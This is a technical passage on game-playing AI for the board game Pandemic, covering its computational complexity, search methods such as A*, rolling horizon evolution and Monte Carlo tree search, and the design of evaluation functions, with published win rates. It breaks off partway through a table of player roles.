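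Macro-actions also leave a large search. Suppose a player has 20 to choose from and can fit two into a turn. That gives 400 sequences for one turn instead of 2,400, and about 10¹³ for five turns instead of 8 × 10¹⁶. The five-turn total is almost 8,000 times smaller, but still too large for the controller to try every sequence.

### Pandemic is NP-complete

Nakai and Takenaga (2012) proved in *NP-Completeness of Pandemic* that it is NP-complete to decide whether the players can win a generalised version of Pandemic from a given position. NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of them. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem in polynomial time, so the proof is strong evidence that no method can find the best plan in the general game without trying a huge number of sequences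 of moves.

The game has to be generalised because complexity theory studies how the work grows with the size of the problem, and the published game has only one size. Costa (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, gives the example of chess, which theorists extend to n × n boards. For Pandemic, the map and the decks can be as large as necessary. Nakai and Takenaga also assume that the order of the decks is known, so the game involves no chance.

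This version belongs to NP. A proposed solution is a list of everything the players will do, and a computer can check it by playing through the list with the known order of the cards to see whether the team wins. The list can't be too long, because the game ends when the player deck runs out. If any epidemics remain, the problem must also specify the order of the cards after each reshuffle.

Nakai and Takenaga show that the problem is as hard as any in NP by starting from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which was already known to be NP-complete. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. The proof turns any network into a Pandemic position that the players can win if and only if the network has such a cycle. A fast method for Pandemic would therefore also quickly determine whether a network has one.

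The following construction shows how this can work. It has the same main ingredients, but is an illustration and does not reproduce the details of their proof. Take a network of n cities, where n is odd (a small change to the network deals with even numbers), and set up the game like this:

1. One player starts in city S, which has no cubes. Each of the other n − 1 cities has one red cube, and the supply has no red cubes left.
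2. After each of this player's turns, the infection cards put two red cubes on cities that are too far away for anyone to reach. The player must therefore remove two red cubes every turn, or the supply will run out and the team will lose.
3. The player has four actions a turn, and every city in the network has at most one cube. The only way to remove two cubes is to move, treat, move and treat. Both moves must lead to cities that the player hasn't yet visited.
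4. After (n − 1)/2 turns, the player has visited every city except S exactly once.
5. The team has already cured the other three diseases. The player has held four red cards from the start and now draws the fifth. The only research station is two moves beyond S, at the end of a road that leads nowhere else.
6. There are no red cubes left within reach, so the player has to win on the next turn. Four actions are enough for three moves and a cure, but only if the first move leads to S. The last city visited must therefore be a neighbour of S.

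The player can win if and only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, which the player follows from S through all the other cities and back to S. Flying doesn't help, because spending a red card would leave too few for the cure, and all the other cards name empty cities too far away for the player to return in time.

Pandemic requires at least two players, but a second player could remove some of the cubes, and the first would no longer have to visit every city. To keep the other players from affecting the result, the construction places them far from the network and has them draw only cards for distant, empty cities. The infection cards drawn after their turns belong to another disease with plenty of cubes in the supply.

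In the proof, therefore, the difficulty of Pandemic comes from planning a route rather than from coordination. One pawn that has to visit many places in a limited time is enough to make the problem NP-complete. With a known deck and a single controller, the problem stays in NP however many players do useful work, because a computer can still check one combined list of moves.

Two other shared-outcome games have been proved computationally hard even when all the cards are visible. *Hanabi is NP-hard, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards* (2016) deals with a single player who can see the cards, so its result does not depend on the hints that make the real game difficult for people. The 2021 proof for The Crew also assumes visible cards, but keeps several players. The game would be trivial if one player held every card. Its difficulty depends on how the cards are divided among the hands,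 and remains even if one program controls every hand.

The NP-completeness of Pandemic is weak evidence about how hard the published game is for a computer, though Sauma Chacón takes it as a sign that traditional methods are unlikely to work well. The result concerns the worst positions on maps of unlimited size, while the real map has 48 cities and a computer can find the shortest route between any two of them almost instantly. Sauma Chacón's own program used a traditional method, the 1960s search algorithm A*. The shuffled decks, which the proof leaves out, are a more important obstacle in the real game.

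### When the order of the decks is random

With shuffled decks, a team can rarely be certain of winning, so the natural question is whether it can win with at least a given probability. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk study this question for planning problems in general. They assume that the planner can always see the current state, which fits Pandemic if the state is what the players know about the board and decks.

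How hard the planning problem is depends on what counts as a plan. If a plan may specify a different move for every possible outcome, and it ends after a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. If the plan must be a fixed list of actions, whatever happens along the way, the problem is NP^PP-complete. A computer could guess such a list, but checking it would involve adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which it succeeds.

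The first result gives an upper bound on the complexity of Pandemic. The player deck limits the length of the game, so a program could work through every choice and every draw one branch at a time, reusing the same memory. This would take an enormous amount of time but only polynomial space. Generalised Pandemic with random decks is therefore in PSPACE.

Pandemic with shuffled decks is also NP-hard if the problem may specify how likely each order of the cards is, because a known order is then the special case in which one order has probability 1. Littman and colleagues use the same argument to extend results about planning without chance to planning with chance. There seems to be no published proof that the shuffled game is PSPACE-complete, but PSPACE-completeness wouldn't be surprising, since hiding the order makes other games harder. Costa notes that revealing the hidden order in a game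 of this kind can bring its complexity down to NP, and gives Mahjong solitaire as a game that is PSPACE-complete when the order stays hidden.

Littman and colleagues also show that even calculating the exact chance that one fixed list of actions will succeed is hard in general. Pandemic controllers instead estimate it from simulated shuffles. Sfikas and Liapis used only five or ten shuffles in most of their experiments.

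## Search methods that choose moves for every player

The simplest controller for Pandemic goes down a fixed list of priorities and makes the first kind of move that the player can carry out, without simulating any shuffles. More elaborate controllers search for a plan and test it against possible orders of the cards.

### A list of priorities

Sfikas and Liapis wrote such a list for their macro-actions. Whenever a player has to move, the program looks for the first of these that the player can finish in the current turn:

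1. Cure a disease.
2. Treat a city that has three cubes of one colour.
3. Exchange a card with another player or, if that isn't possible yet, go to the right city and wait.
4. Build a research station, if there are fewer than six.
5. Treat a city that has two cubes of one colour.
6. Treat a city that has one cube of a colour.
7. Walk away.

If a player has several macro-actions of the same kind, the program picks one at random.

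The list's order is the same in every position, which leads to some poor moves. Suppose a city has three cubes, but its infection card is already in the discard pile and no epidemic can come for two turns. The city can probably wait, and a person might use the turn to pass a teammate the fifth card for a cure, but treating the city comes first on the list. If two cities have three cubes, either is equally likely to be chosen, even if only one of them has its card near the top of the infection deck.

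The list won 8.3% of games from the ten starting positions that Sfikas and Liapis chose, which were among the easiest for it. It won less than 1% of random four-player games on the easy setting.

A controller can also try every available action in the forward model and choose the one that leads to the best position according to an evaluation function, a formula that scores an unfinished game. Sauma Chacón tested such a program in 2020. It won 2.27% of 3,000 two-player games with four epidemics, but only one in 3,000 four-player games. A program that moved at random won none of its 27,000 games with various numbers of players and epidemics. A team needs four cures to win a game, and the random program found only five in total across the 3,000 easiest games.

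### Planning with A*

In Pandemic, a cure may take several journeys and a card exchange, so looking one action ahead isn't enough. Sauma Chacón therefore used A*, an algorithm that finds routes from a starting point to a goal. Here, the points on a route are game positions and the steps between them are actions. For each position, A* adds the number of actions taken to reach it to an estimate of how many more the goal requires. It repeatedly takes the position with the lowest total and examines what each possible action would lead to.

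If the estimate is never too high, the first complete plan that A* finds is one of the shortest. Sauma Chacón's estimate doesn't guarantee a shortest plan, because it mixes several signs of progress and danger and is often much higher than the true number of actions. The program uses it mainly to decide where to search first.

Winning the whole game is usually too distant a goal to search for, so the program works towards nearer ones:

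1. It chooses between two goals. If a player has enough cards for a cure, or is one short and could get it from a teammate, the goal is to discover a cure. Otherwise the goal is to survive for two turns.
2. It searches for sequences of actions that reach the goal, on the assumption that all the players are working towards it. The search ignores the cards that players will draw along the way.
3. It stops after expanding 3,500 positions, which takes about ten seconds.
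4. It simulates the cards that could come up during the plans it has found, and calculates the average score of each plan's final position.
5. It carries out the plan with the best average until the players see new cards, and then plans again.

With about seven options per action, 3,500 expansions are enough to try every sequence of five actions. But the eight actions in two full turns allow almost six million sequences, so the program depends on its estimate to find the good ones.

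The simulated cards in step 4 can change which plan the program chooses. Suppose one plan passes a card that will make a cure possible, another treats a crowded city, and the team will lose at the next outbreak. Passing the card looks better if the program ignores new infections, but it loses the game at once in some simulations, so treating the city may have a better average result. The simulations only compare plans that the search has already found, so they can't add a plan that protects the right city if the search missed it.

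In 2020 the planner won 34.27% (±1.7 percentage points) of 3,000 two-player games with four epidemics. It averaged 2.80 cures per game, compared with 0.90 for the program that looked one action ahead. With three players the planner won 21.73% of games and the other program won 0.60%. With four players the planner won 15.60% and the other program won 0.03%. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so the improvement must come from searching further and simulating the cards. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

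### Evolving a plan

A rolling horizon evolutionary algorithm, or RHEA, starts with a complete plan for the next few turns and improves it by trial and error. In the version by Sfikas and Liapis, the plan is a list of macro-actions for each turn up to the horizon, which was five player turns in most of their experiments. The controller makes each decision as follows:

1. It writes a first plan, called the seed, by following the priority list.
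2. It simulates the plan with several shuffles of the unseen cards and averages the scores of the final positions.
3. It mutates a copy of the plan. In each turn that it selects for change, it picks a macro-action at random and deletes it, along with everything that comes after it in that turn.
4. It repairs the copy. It plays the plan forward with a new shuffle until it reaches the gap, inserts a macro-action of a randomly chosen kind, and uses the priority list to fill the rest of the turn.
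5. It simulates the repaired copy and replaces the old plan if the copy has a higher average score.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds, called generations. It then plays the first macro-action of the surviving plan and starts again from step 1.

Mutations let the controller depart from the fixed order of the priority list. For example, the seed might send the medic to a city with three cubes, and a mutation might replace that trip with a card exchange. If the city rarely has an outbreak in the simulations, the exchange will probably score higher and stay in the plan.

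The controller's win rate depended heavily on how much computing it did. Sfikas and Liapis varied the number of generations and the number of shuffles used to score each plan, and played 1,000 games with each combination, starting from their ten chosen positions. The table gives some of their 2021 results, with the average time per decision on a desktop computer.

| Generations | 1 shuffle per plan | 10 shuffles per plan | 80 shuffles per plan |
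|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.7% (0.09 s) | 19.5% (0.13 s) | 30.1% (0.45 s) |
| 50 | 17.1% (0.17 s) | 30.2% (0.30 s) | 40.0% (0.78 s) |
| 100 | 23.8% (0.34 s) | 38.9% (0.59 s) | 44.7% (1.47 s) |
| 200 | 28.2% (0.73 s) | 44.1% (1.07 s) | 52.6% (2.96 s) |

The controller did only slightly better with the smallest budget than the priority list it started from, but with the largest it won more than half its games and still took less than three seconds per decision. Sfikas and Liapis saw no sign that the win rate had stopped rising, though each improvement took more time than the last. At 80 shuffles, going from 100 to 200 generations doubled the time and added about eight percentage points to the win rate.

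Scoring each plan on a single shuffle is a poor use of computing time. The controller won 28.2% of its games with 200 generations and one shuffle, but 40.0% with 50 generations and 80 shuffles, although both took about three-quarters of a second. With only one shuffle, a bad plan can replace a good one because the cards it was tested on happened to be harmless.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. With 1,000 games, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Sfikas and Liapis tested the combination of 100 generations and five shuffles in two experiments, and it won 35.1% of its games in one and 32.4% in the other.

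Runs on random games used 100 generations, ten shuffles and a shorter horizon of three turns. The controller won 19.7% of easy four-player games, at least 27 times the priority list's win rate. With two players, it won three to six times as many games as the list, depending on the difficulty.

### Strategy fusion and fixed plans

A planner can choose bad moves even if it shuffles the unseen cards correctly. Suppose it samples many possible orders of the deck, finds the best moves for each order separately, and averages the results. In each sample, it chooses moves as if the players knew which cards were coming. Real players have to move before they see the cards, so they can't use a different strategy for each order. Researchers call the error of assuming they can "strategy fusion".

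Suppose the team will lose at the next outbreak. The top four cards of the infection deck are Lagos, Lima, Paris and Tokyo in an unknown order, and the players will turn over two of them at the end of the turn. Lagos and Lima have three cubes each, and the other two cities have none. No epidemic can come this turn. The current player is in Buenos Aires and has no useful cards for flying. After moving to São Paulo, the player can treat either Lagos or Lima, but doesn't have enough actions to treat both.

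Whichever city the player treats, the other city's card comes up with probability 1/2, so the team's real chance of surviving is 1/2. A planner that solves each card order separately always treats the city whose card is coming. It loses only when both cards come up, which happens with one of the six possible pairs, so it estimates the chance of survival at 5/6. If another first move gave the team a real chance of 2/3, the planner would reject it and treat a city instead, which is worse.

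Even if each sampled order is fair, the planner's moves depend on information that the player won't have. This is a different mistake from leaving the deck's real order in the simulator.

RHEA avoids strategy fusion because it scores the same list of moves on every shuffle. A plan to treat Lagos succeeds in half the simulations, which matches its true chance of success. The A* planner also avoids strategy fusion because it completes each plan before it simulates any cards.

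A fixed plan has the opposite fault, because the players can't react to what they see. Suppose this turn's infections will bring either Lagos or Lima to three cubes, with equal probability, and the next player can reach either city. A real player would treat the right one every time, but in a fixed plan the city has to be chosen in advance, so it's the right one in only half the simulations. The controller will therefore undervalue moves that keep several options open, such as leaving the medic halfway between two regions.

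In simulations, Sfikas and Liapis's controller follows its plan even when the plan no longer fits the board. In their example, the plan is to treat London, and the player still travels there and wastes the action if the simulation has left no cubes in the city. This wouldn't happen in the actual game, because the controller makes a new plan after every macro-action. But it chooses each move partly on the basis of simulations in which later players waste actions. The more turns the plan covers, the more often these simulated players will do so.

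The ideal plan would give a separate response to each set of cards the players might see, but even a single turn has far too many possible draws for this to be practical. A program could instead group similar outcomes, for instance by which threatened cities came up, and plan a response for each group.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, can represent such responses because it builds a branching tree of possible continuations. It repeats four steps:

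1. It follows the tree from the current position, favouring moves that have done well so far but sometimes trying others, until it reaches a position with an untried move.
2. It adds the position that results from that move.
3. It plays on from there at random, either to the end of the game or for a fixed number of moves. This simulated continuation is called a rollout.
4. It scores the result and uses the score to update every position on the path.

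When the program runs out of time, it plays the move it has tried most often. With one controller and a shared outcome, it can look for the highest team score on every turn, whereas in a competitive game it has to consider that each player wants a different result.

The main published evidence against tree search in Pandemic comes from the Tabletop Games Framework (TAG), a collection of programmed games. Gaina, Balla and colleagues reported in *TAG* (2020) that MCTS had the best or joint-best win rate in five of the framework's six competitive games, but a team of four copies won none of 100 games of Pandemic. They concluded that their programs couldn't do the long-term planning that Pandemic requires.

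Tree search alone doesn't explain the 2020 failure in Pandemic, because the framework's RHEA also won none of its 100 games. A different version of RHEA won about a fifth of random four-player games in 2021, so the way programmers set up the search matters a great deal.

The framework's RHEA started from a random list of ten basic actions, without a priority list or macro-actions. Its budget of 4,000 calls to the forward model allowed at most 400 simulations of the list, while Sfikas and Liapis's controller ran about 1,000 simulations of three whole turns. The framework's version also planned only for its own player and assumed that everybody else would move at random. This default is convenient for a program that has to play many different games, but it is particularly unsuitable for Pandemic. A teammate who moves at random will hardly ever turn up to exchange a card, so the program had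 little reason to plan an exchange.

Much of the MCTS program's search probably ended before the current player had finished moving, and before any new infections appeared on the board. With about eleven options per action, an evenly spread search of 4,000 positions would cover all sequences of three actions and about a sixth of those with four. MCTS can look further along a few promising lines, but this program scored each new position immediately instead of using rollouts. Gaina and colleagues had removed the rollouts because the program did better without them in early tests.

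The program also stored one game state at each point in the tree. If a move led to a card draw, the search beyond it always used the card drawn the first time. The search could then plan around a card that the real player might never draw, which is the same kind of error as strategy fusion. The program could instead store only the moves and draw new cards each time the search passes through that point.

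A hundred games are also too few to distinguish a controller that never wins from one that rarely wins. A controller that wins 3% of its games on average has about a 5% chance of losing all 100. The priority list of Sfikas and Liapis, which wins less than 1% of random four-player games, would lose all 100 about half the time or more.

Gaina and Balla presented a Pandemic competition for the framework in August 2022, according to the Game AI Research Group's *GAIG @ IEEE COG 2022* (2022). The paper on the competition, *TAG* (2022), includes new baseline results for sample programs, but its abstract gives no win rates, so the competition doesn't show whether a better-designed tree search would work.

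Later research on MCTS in the framework has mostly concerned other games. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022), by Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, compared how the method behaves in eight games and left out Pandemic because it is purely cooperative. The project's page, *Tabletop Games Framework (TAG)*, lists papers up to 2025, and none of their titles mentions Pandemic. MultiTree MCTS keeps a separate tree for each player, and its developers found it particularly helpful when players act at the same time. It could therefore still be useful for shared-outcome games with simultaneous moves, such as Spirit Island.

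No one seems to have published a test of a tree search for Pandemic that uses macro-actions and plans for the whole team, though this is the obvious next step. Sfikas and Liapis note that RHEA has often performed at least as well as MCTS in other games and seems to work better with macro-actions than with single moves. That is a reason to try RHEA first, but in 2021 they compared their controller only with the priority list.

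### Controllers that learn

A controller can also learn from many games which moves tend to work, and then choose moves with little or no search. In reinforcement learning, a program plays repeatedly and becomes more likely to choose moves that led to higher rewards. The resulting policy gives a move for any position, so it can react to new cards without having planned for them.

Balla, Long and colleagues (2024) connected the framework to reinforcement learning software in *PyTAG*. They trained programs by self-play, in which a program plays against earlier copies of itself. They describe Pandemic as fully cooperative and suitable for a central controller, but all seven games in their experiments were competitive.

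Pandemic would be difficult to learn from wins and losses alone. The default reward in their software is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An untrained program plays more or less at random, and random play won none of Sauma Chacón's 27,000 games, so the program would receive −1 every time and could not learn which moves are good. Two of the software's other rewards compare a player's score or rank with those of the other players, so they don't help when every player has the same result.

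The programmer therefore has to provide some earlier reward. Rewarding each cure might not be enough at first, since cures are also very rare in random play. The programmer could also reward smaller signs of progress or start the program on an easier version of the game. The program could also begin by imitating a planner that already wins some games. Sfikas and Liapis also mention work on other games in which a learned policy provided RHEA's first plan, or machine learning replaced the hand-written evaluation function.

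Programs trained by reinforcement learning achieve nearly perfect scores in Hanabi, a shared-outcome game, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey. Their performance drops sharply with partners they haven't trained with, but this matters less for a controller that plays every seat. Hanabi also gives points for partial success, so a program's early scores can show whether it is improving. Pandemic's win-or-lose result gives much less information.

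*Quantum Frog* (May 2026) applies reinforcement learning to a turn-based game on an 8×8 grid, in which two frogs must both get through traffic alive. It examines how the number of cars affects the win rate, what kind of coordination the programs learn, and whether cooperation depends on the learning algorithm. These questions are useful for designing cooperative games, but the task is much simpler than Pandemic, which involves managing four diseases and two hidden decks on a map of 48 cities.

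As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a win rate for a reinforcement-learning controller in Pandemic. This doesn't mean the method would fail, since researchers in this area have done little work on the game. The win rates of planners from 2020 and 2021 are not a reliable guide to what a learned controller could achieve now.

### Choosing a method

The A* planner and RHEA have the best published results for Pandemic, and they performed about equally well in random games. The comparison is only approximate because both programs played reduced versions of the game and one of their four roles differed. The A* planner had the quarantine specialist, who protects nearby cities from infection, while RHEA had the operations expert, who builds research stations without spending cards.

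| Players and difficulty | A* planner (2020) | RHEA (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Four players, easy | 15.6% | 19.7% |
| Two players, hard | 5.7% | 6% |
| Three players, hard | 2.5% | 4% |
| Four players, hard | 1.7% | 1% |

RHEA was much faster, taking around half a second per decision, though it usually had to make several decisions in a turn. The A* planner took about ten seconds each time it planned. Some of this difference may come from the software and computers rather than the methods. RHEA can also use extra time to improve its plan, because it always has a complete one.

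A* is attractive mainly because it can find useful sequences of basic actions that the macro-actions leave out, but this freedom also makes its search larger. Sfikas and Liapis expected A* to have more trouble with the operations expert, since each new research station creates more routes to consider. They suggested using A* to generate RHEA's first plan, which would give the evolutionary search a much better starting point than the priority list.

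The priority list is still worth writing because it is easy to check, takes very little computing, and can supply moves for a search that would otherwise start at random. It also gives later programs a baseline. A controller that can't win more often than a short list of rules probably has a fault in its simulator or evaluation function.

Tree search is most promising where the right move depends heavily on the next few cards, because it can plan different responses to them. In a fair trial in Pandemic, the search would use macro-actions, plan for every player, redraw the cards on each simulation and look beyond the current turn. Learning makes most sense for someone who needs a controller to play a very large number of games, since training takes a lot of computation but each move afterwards can be almost immediate. A designer testing hundreds of rule changes might benefit from that speed,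 but would have to check that the controller still played well after each change, or retrain it.

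## Weighing progress towards a win against the risk of losing

A plan for the next five turns of Pandemic usually ends with the game still going. To compare such plans, RHEA and the A* planner need an evaluation function that reflects how close the team is to curing all four diseases and how close it is to losing.

### Why wins and losses are not enough

The simplest score would be 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a game still in progress. Early in the game, this score would hardly distinguish one plan from another. Four cures normally take 20 cards. The players start with eight or nine between them and draw two a turn, so a team without the scientist can't win before the seventh turn. A planner that looks five turns ahead from the start would find no wins and few losses, so almost every plan would score 0.5. RHEA replaces a plan only with a better one, so it would mostly keep its first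 plan and play like the priority list.

Other games have the same problem. The project page *Tabletop Games Framework (TAG)* lists sparse rewards and long games among the difficulties that modern tabletop games pose for programs that learn.

### Hopeful and cautious formulas

Sfikas and Liapis tested two "optimistic" scores, which measure progress towards a win, and four "pessimistic" ones, which measure distance from a loss. All six run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

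The more detailed optimistic score uses the team's ability to cure each disease t. This is A(t) = 1 if the team has already cured it, and otherwise

A(t) = maxₚ min(1, h(p, t) / C(p))

Here h(p, t) is the number of cards of that colour in player p's hand, and C(p) is the number that player needs for a cure, which is four for the scientist and five for anyone else. If the best red hand has three of the five cards it needs, the ability to cure red is 0.6.

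If N is the number of diseases cured, the two optimistic scores are:

- **Cures:** N / 4
- **Ability to cure:** (1 / 1.3) · [¼ · Σₜ A(t) + 0.3 · N / 4]

The last term of the second score gives extra credit for a completed cure, beyond the credit for a hand that could produce one. The paper prints this term with N instead of N / 4. With N, the score would reach 1.69 when the team has cured all four diseases, but Sfikas and Liapis say that their scores never exceed 1, so the formula above uses N / 4, the fraction of diseases cured.

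For the pessimistic scores, let c(t) be the number of cubes of colour t left in the supply, out of 24, and let B be the number of outbreaks so far:

- **Average supply:** ¼ · Σₜ c(t) / 24
- **Scarcest colour:** minₜ c(t) / 24
- **Product:** the four values of c(t) / 24 multiplied together
- **Outbreaks:** 1 − B / 8

The team loses as soon as any one colour runs out, so the average score across colours can be high even when the team is in serious danger. If the supply has six red cubes and 20 of each other colour, the average is 0.69, but the scarcest-colour score is 0.25 and the product is 0.14.

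None of these formulas treats a finished game differently from an unfinished one. A plan that cures a disease and then loses to the eighth outbreak could score higher than a plan that survives. Sfikas and Liapis therefore tested each score f in three versions:

| Simulated result | Plain f | w(f) | p(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game won | f | 1 | 1 |
| Game still going | f | f | f |
| Game lost | f | 0 | 0.1 · f |

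The third version lets the controller distinguish a narrow defeat from a heavy one. This helps when every plan loses in the simulations, because w(f) would score them all at 0 and the search would have no basis for choosing between them.

### A worked choice between treating and trading

The best-performing score in the experiment was the average of two measures, ability to cure and scarcest colour. Suppose the team has cured one disease, its ability to cure the other three is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and the scarcest colour has six of its 24 cubes left in the supply.

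1. The average ability to cure is (1 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.625.
2. The one completed cure adds 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075. Dividing the total by 1.3 gives 0.538.
3. The scarcest-colour score is 6/24 = 0.25.
4. The average of 0.538 and 0.25 is about 0.39.

The current player can either remove two cubes of the scarcest colour or pass a card that raises the 0.6 to 0.8. Removing the cubes brings the supply to eight, and if no other colour has fewer, the score rises to about 0.44. Passing the card raises it to only about 0.41. The controller will therefore remove the cubes, unless the simulated cards change the ranking.

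This score gives almost equal weight to one cube of the scarcest colour (0.021) and one card in the best hand of a player who needs five (0.019). A cube of any other colour is worth nothing, even in a city about to have an outbreak. The controller reacts to that danger only if the simulated infections make that colour the scarcest or lose the game.

Curing a disease also raises the score very little. A player who already holds the necessary cards adds only 0.029 by using them, less than the gain from removing two scarce cubes. The fourth cure is an exception because it wins the game. With the formula as printed, a cure would add 0.115, so the correction changes the balance between curing and treating. Anyone who reuses the score should check which version is in the published code.

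### What happened when the controller used each score

Sfikas and Liapis tested each score in 100 games from each of their ten starting positions. RHEA planned five turns ahead, with 100 generations and five shuffles per plan. The baseline was the priority list, which won 8.3% of games from the same positions.

The purely pessimistic scores did much worse than the baseline in their plain versions, and about as well as the baseline with the special rules for finished games. They don't directly reward collecting cards or curing diseases, and the reward for a win has no effect until a win is within five turns. In the games it lost, the controller that used the product score lasted an average of 21.3 turns out of a possible 23. Outbreaks caused 22% of its losses and a shortage of cubes caused 6.3%. In the remaining 72% or so, it kept the diseases under control but ran out of player cards before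 curing them.

Controllers using purely optimistic scores won more often but also lost sooner. When the score was the plain count of cures, lost games lasted only 14.3 turns on average. When it was the ability to cure, outbreaks caused 56% of losses and a shortage of cubes caused 24%. The optimistic controllers exchanged cards more often than the priority list and treated diseases less often, while the pessimistic ones did the reverse.

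The best single score was the count of cures with w(f), which improved on the baseline by an average of 120% across the ten positions. The best mixture, p(f) applied to the average of ability to cure and scarcest colour, improved on it by 302% and won 29.3% of its games. (That is about three and a half times the baseline's overall win rate. The 302% is presumably an average of the improvements in the separate positions.)

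Picking the best of 24 mixtures tends to favour a lucky one, but this result held up in a later experiment with the same settings, where the same controller won 31.4% of its games. Several other mixtures did almost as well, so the evidence for combining the two kinds of score is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. A different mixture might be best in random games.

The count of cures was the better optimistic score on its own, but ability to cure was much better in mixtures. This may be because of how RHEA handles ties. Most short plans complete the same number of cures, so the controller often keeps the moves suggested by the priority list, which are reasonably sensible. Once the score includes the supply of cubes, the controller can almost always find a plan that improves it. The count of cures gives no reward for collecting cards instead, while ability to cure rewards every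 useful card.

Treating finished games separately did not always help. The plain version of a mixture often did better than the other two, especially w(f). This may be because a single simulated loss has a large effect on an average of five. In the worked position, it lowers the score by 0.07 or 0.08, which is more than either move adds, so one unlucky shuffle can make the controller reject a good plan.

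### The seven parts of the A* planner's score

Sauma Chacón's score for the A* planner is a weighted sum of seven quantities, and lower is better:

| Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|
| Diseases still to cure | 24 |
| Cards the best hand still lacks, added up over the uncured diseases | 1 |
| Discarded city cards of uncured colours | 0.5 |
| Cubes on the map | 0.6 |
| Average distance between cities, multiplied by the fraction of turns left | 0.6 |
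| Each player's average distance from the cubes on the map, added up | 0.5 |
| Each player's distance from the nearest research station, added up | 0.5 |

The planner favors positions with players near the cubes only when its current goal is to survive, and positions with players near a station only when its goal is to cure a disease. It also scores the distance between cities, which rewards building stations because players can travel directly from one to another. This reward shrinks as the game goes on because there is less time to use the stations.

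In the worked example, removing two cubes is again the better choice under this formula. Ignoring the players' final positions, it improves the score by 1.2, compared with 1 for passing the card. But the two formulas give cures very different weights. A new cure improves Sauma Chacón's score by at least 24, as much as removing 40 cubes. In the mixture that Sfikas and Liapis used, with the corrected formula, a cure is worth about 1.4 cubes of the scarcest colour once a player has the cards.

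The planners can partly compensate for such differences. RHEA starts from a priority list that puts cures first, so it will often cure a disease even if a cure adds little to the score. Still, the two sets of weights can't both be good estimates of how much a cure improves the team's chance of winning.

The count of discards tracks lost cards, which the RHEA scores ignore. When the best hand has two of the five cards needed to cure a colour, the ability to cure score for that colour stays at 0.4, even if the players have discarded too many of the others for anyone to complete the set. Sfikas and Liapis suggested using the other planner's formulas to decide which cards to discard or exchange.

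Their scores also leave out the number of cards left in the player deck, so the controller doesn't account for time running out until its simulations reach the end of the deck. With 80 shuffles per plan, the controller got better at preventing outbreaks, and running out of cards became the main way it lost. Sauma Chacón's formula includes the remaining time, but only to reduce the value of research stations.

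### How fixed weights distort play

Sauma Chacón chose the weights by a grid search, trying combinations of preset values and keeping the one that worked best. The planner uses the same weights throughout the game, so removing a red cube improves the score by 0.6 whether the supply has 15 red cubes left or none, although with none left the next red infection loses the game. The scarcest-colour score has a milder version of the same fault, because going from two cubes to one worsens the score no more than going from twelve to eleven.

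Fixed weights can also make a planner waste its partner's cards. Passing a card to the best hand improves Sauma Chacón's score by 1. If the partner already has seven cards and must discard one, the discard worsens the score by at most 0.5, as long as it doesn't come from the best hand of an uncured colour. The planner therefore tends to pass the card even if the partner loses one the team might need. In one recorded game, it passed yellow cards to a human player, who had to discard others to make room.

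A program could change the weights as the game develops, and Sauma Chacón proposes a function that would choose them each turn. A program could also score progress and danger separately and keep every plan that no other plan beats on both. Sfikas and Liapis got worse results when they first tried searching with several objectives at once, but thought that a larger population of plans might help. The controller would still have to choose one plan to play, so it would need some way to compare progress with danger.

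### Estimating the chance of winning

The ideal evaluation function is the probability that the team wins from a position. It measures cards, cubes and time in the same unit, so nobody has to decide how many cubes a card is worth. It also accounts for risk correctly, which the hand-made scores can fail to do.

Suppose a controller looks three turns ahead when eight turns remain. Plan A keeps the map under control but leaves too little time for the last cures, so it cannot win. Plan B gathers cards quickly. It loses within three turns half the time and otherwise gives the team an 80% chance of winning, for an overall chance of 40%. A hand-made score might give 0.6 to the position after plan A, 0.7 to plan B's good outcome and, before the penalty, 0.6 to its bad one. With p(f), plan B averages 0.38, so the controller chooses plan A even though only plan B can win.

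Nobody knows the true probabilities. A controller can estimate them with rollouts, which are simulations played to the end, and Sfikas and Liapis note that these can replace the biases of a hand-made score. But rollouts only estimate the chance that the simulated players will win. If those players follow the priority list, they will rarely win, and they may waste a promising position that a better controller could have won. Small differences also take many rollouts to detect, and it would take about 2,300 for each plan to reliably tell a 1% chance of winning from a 2% chance.

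A program could instead learn the probabilities from finished games. It would record the cards, cubes, outbreaks and remaining turns at many points in each game, note whether the team went on to win, and fit a formula that predicts the result. This would be feasible with the existing controllers. RHEA's 10,000 random easy four-player games include nearly 2,000 wins, which should be enough to fit a few weights.

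The resulting formula would have its own biases. For example, if the controller that played those games rarely built research stations, the games would contain little evidence of what stations are worth to a team that uses them well. Refitting the formula to new games played by the improved controller would reduce this problem but might not remove it. No one seems to have published a Pandemic controller that uses an estimate of this kind.

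Language models can also write the formula. In *From Code to Play* (2024), models wrote functions for twelve competitive tabletop games, with values near 1 for a certain win and near 0 for a certain loss. A simple search used the functions to choose moves. The best ones beat the baseline's scoring in ten games and matched it in the other two. Revisions were often no better than a model's first attempt, so starting over several times worked better than one long series of revisions. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Murphy (2025) had a language model write both the simulator and the functions that score positions for MCTS, and tested the method on ten games.

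The experiment with twelve games did not include Pandemic, but a designer could use the same approach and keep the function that wins most often over many shuffles. The function's weights would still be chosen rather than fitted to game results, even if a model chose them, and a score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance of winning. The designer can check by playing many games from positions that score 0.7 and counting the wins.

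## Roles with different abilities

The evaluation functions for Pandemic treat the players almost alike, except that the scientist needs only four cards for a cure. But each player has a role with its own abilities, so the best move in a given position can depend on whose turn it is.

### What the seven roles change

A role can change what an action requires, what it does, when a player may use it, or whose pawn it moves. The table groups the roles by these four kinds of change, using Sauma Chacón's descriptions.

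| Role | Ability | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | Cures a disease with four cards of its colour instead of five | Cost |
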